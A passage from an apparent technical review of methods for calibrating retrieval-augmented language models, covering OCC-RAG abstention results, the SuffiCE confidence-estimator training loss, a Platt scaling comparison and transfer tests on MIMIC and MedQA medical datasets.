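Savkin and colleagues' main results do not include false abstention, so it is hard to separate the model's threshold from its discrimination. OCC-RAG-0.6B must have answered at least the 36.6% of answerable questions it got right. Even if it abstained on all the others, its d′ would be about 0.8, and the true figure is probably higher. The multi-step training examples used passages from MuSiQue's training portion, so the test resembles what the model was trained on. The best evidence of transfer is for answering rather than abstaining.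 On questions about financial tables, the 0.6B model scored 75.0 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers, compared with 66.3 for Qwen3-0.6B in reasoning mode.

Training a model to rely on documents also makes it repeat their errors. In one example, a passage states that Charles de Gaulle was elected the first US president in 2022, and OCC-RAG-1.7B gives his name as the answer. Its developers correctly count this as faithful reading, but GRAB-RAG would count it as a failure.

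### Training a confidence estimate instead of the answers

A developer can also leave the answering model frozen and train a copy of it to decide whether to answer. Li and colleagues do this with SuffiCE, published in October 2026. For each set of evidence, the target is p, the share of the frozen model's ten answers that were correct. As in their tests of the untrained models, the confidence, c, is the probability of choosing to answer instead of seeking more information. Training minimises:

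loss = −p × log c − (1 − p) × log(1 − c)

If two of the ten answers were right, this loss is lowest when c is 0.2. The copy gets no label showing which set it has, so it must rely on the content.

On MuSiQue, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rose from 0.34 to 0.61 for Qwen3.5-4B and from 0.36 to 0.67 for Qwen3.5-9B. The 9B model's confidence with only the first two paragraphs of a three-step chain fell from 0.71 to 0.16, much closer to its 6% success rate. In the case of the baby with Hirschsprung disease, the 9B model's confidence from the history and X-ray fell from 0.99 to 0.51, and adding the biopsy raised it to 0.97.

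Li and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which stretches or shifts the model's original confidence scores but can't change their order. For the 9B model on MuSiQue, the average squared error was 0.197 before training, 0.099 after Platt scaling and 0.078 with SuffiCE. Rescaling alone would have achieved about four-fifths of SuffiCE's reduction. The rest reflects better ranking, as AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers rose from 0.752 to 0.828.

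Examples with missing evidence produced only part of this benefit. When Li and colleagues trained the 9B model for the same number of steps on complete evidence alone, its correlation still reached 0.53. Some of the benefit seems to have come from learning which questions are hard.

SuffiCE predicts whether the model will answer correctly, which isn't quite the same as whether it has sufficient evidence. If the model can usually guess correctly from the last paragraph of a chain, training raises its confidence in those cases even though part of the chain is missing. A developer who wants answers based strictly on documents would need different training targets.

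The transfer tests used the medical datasets MIMIC, where the model chooses among four abdominal diseases, and MedQA, where it names a diagnosis without a list of options. Training an estimator for Qwen3.5-9B on MIMIC raised AUROC on MedQA from 0.746 to 0.779, about half the gain from training on MedQA itself. Training on MedQA raised AUROC on MIMIC from 0.689 to 0.746. The confidence levels transferred badly because success is much more common on MIMIC. The estimator trained on MedQA was too cautious there, and its squared error was 0.167, worse than the untrained model's 0.124. A hospital that used such an estimator on a new kind of case would have to reset the confidence cut-off with its own labelled cases.
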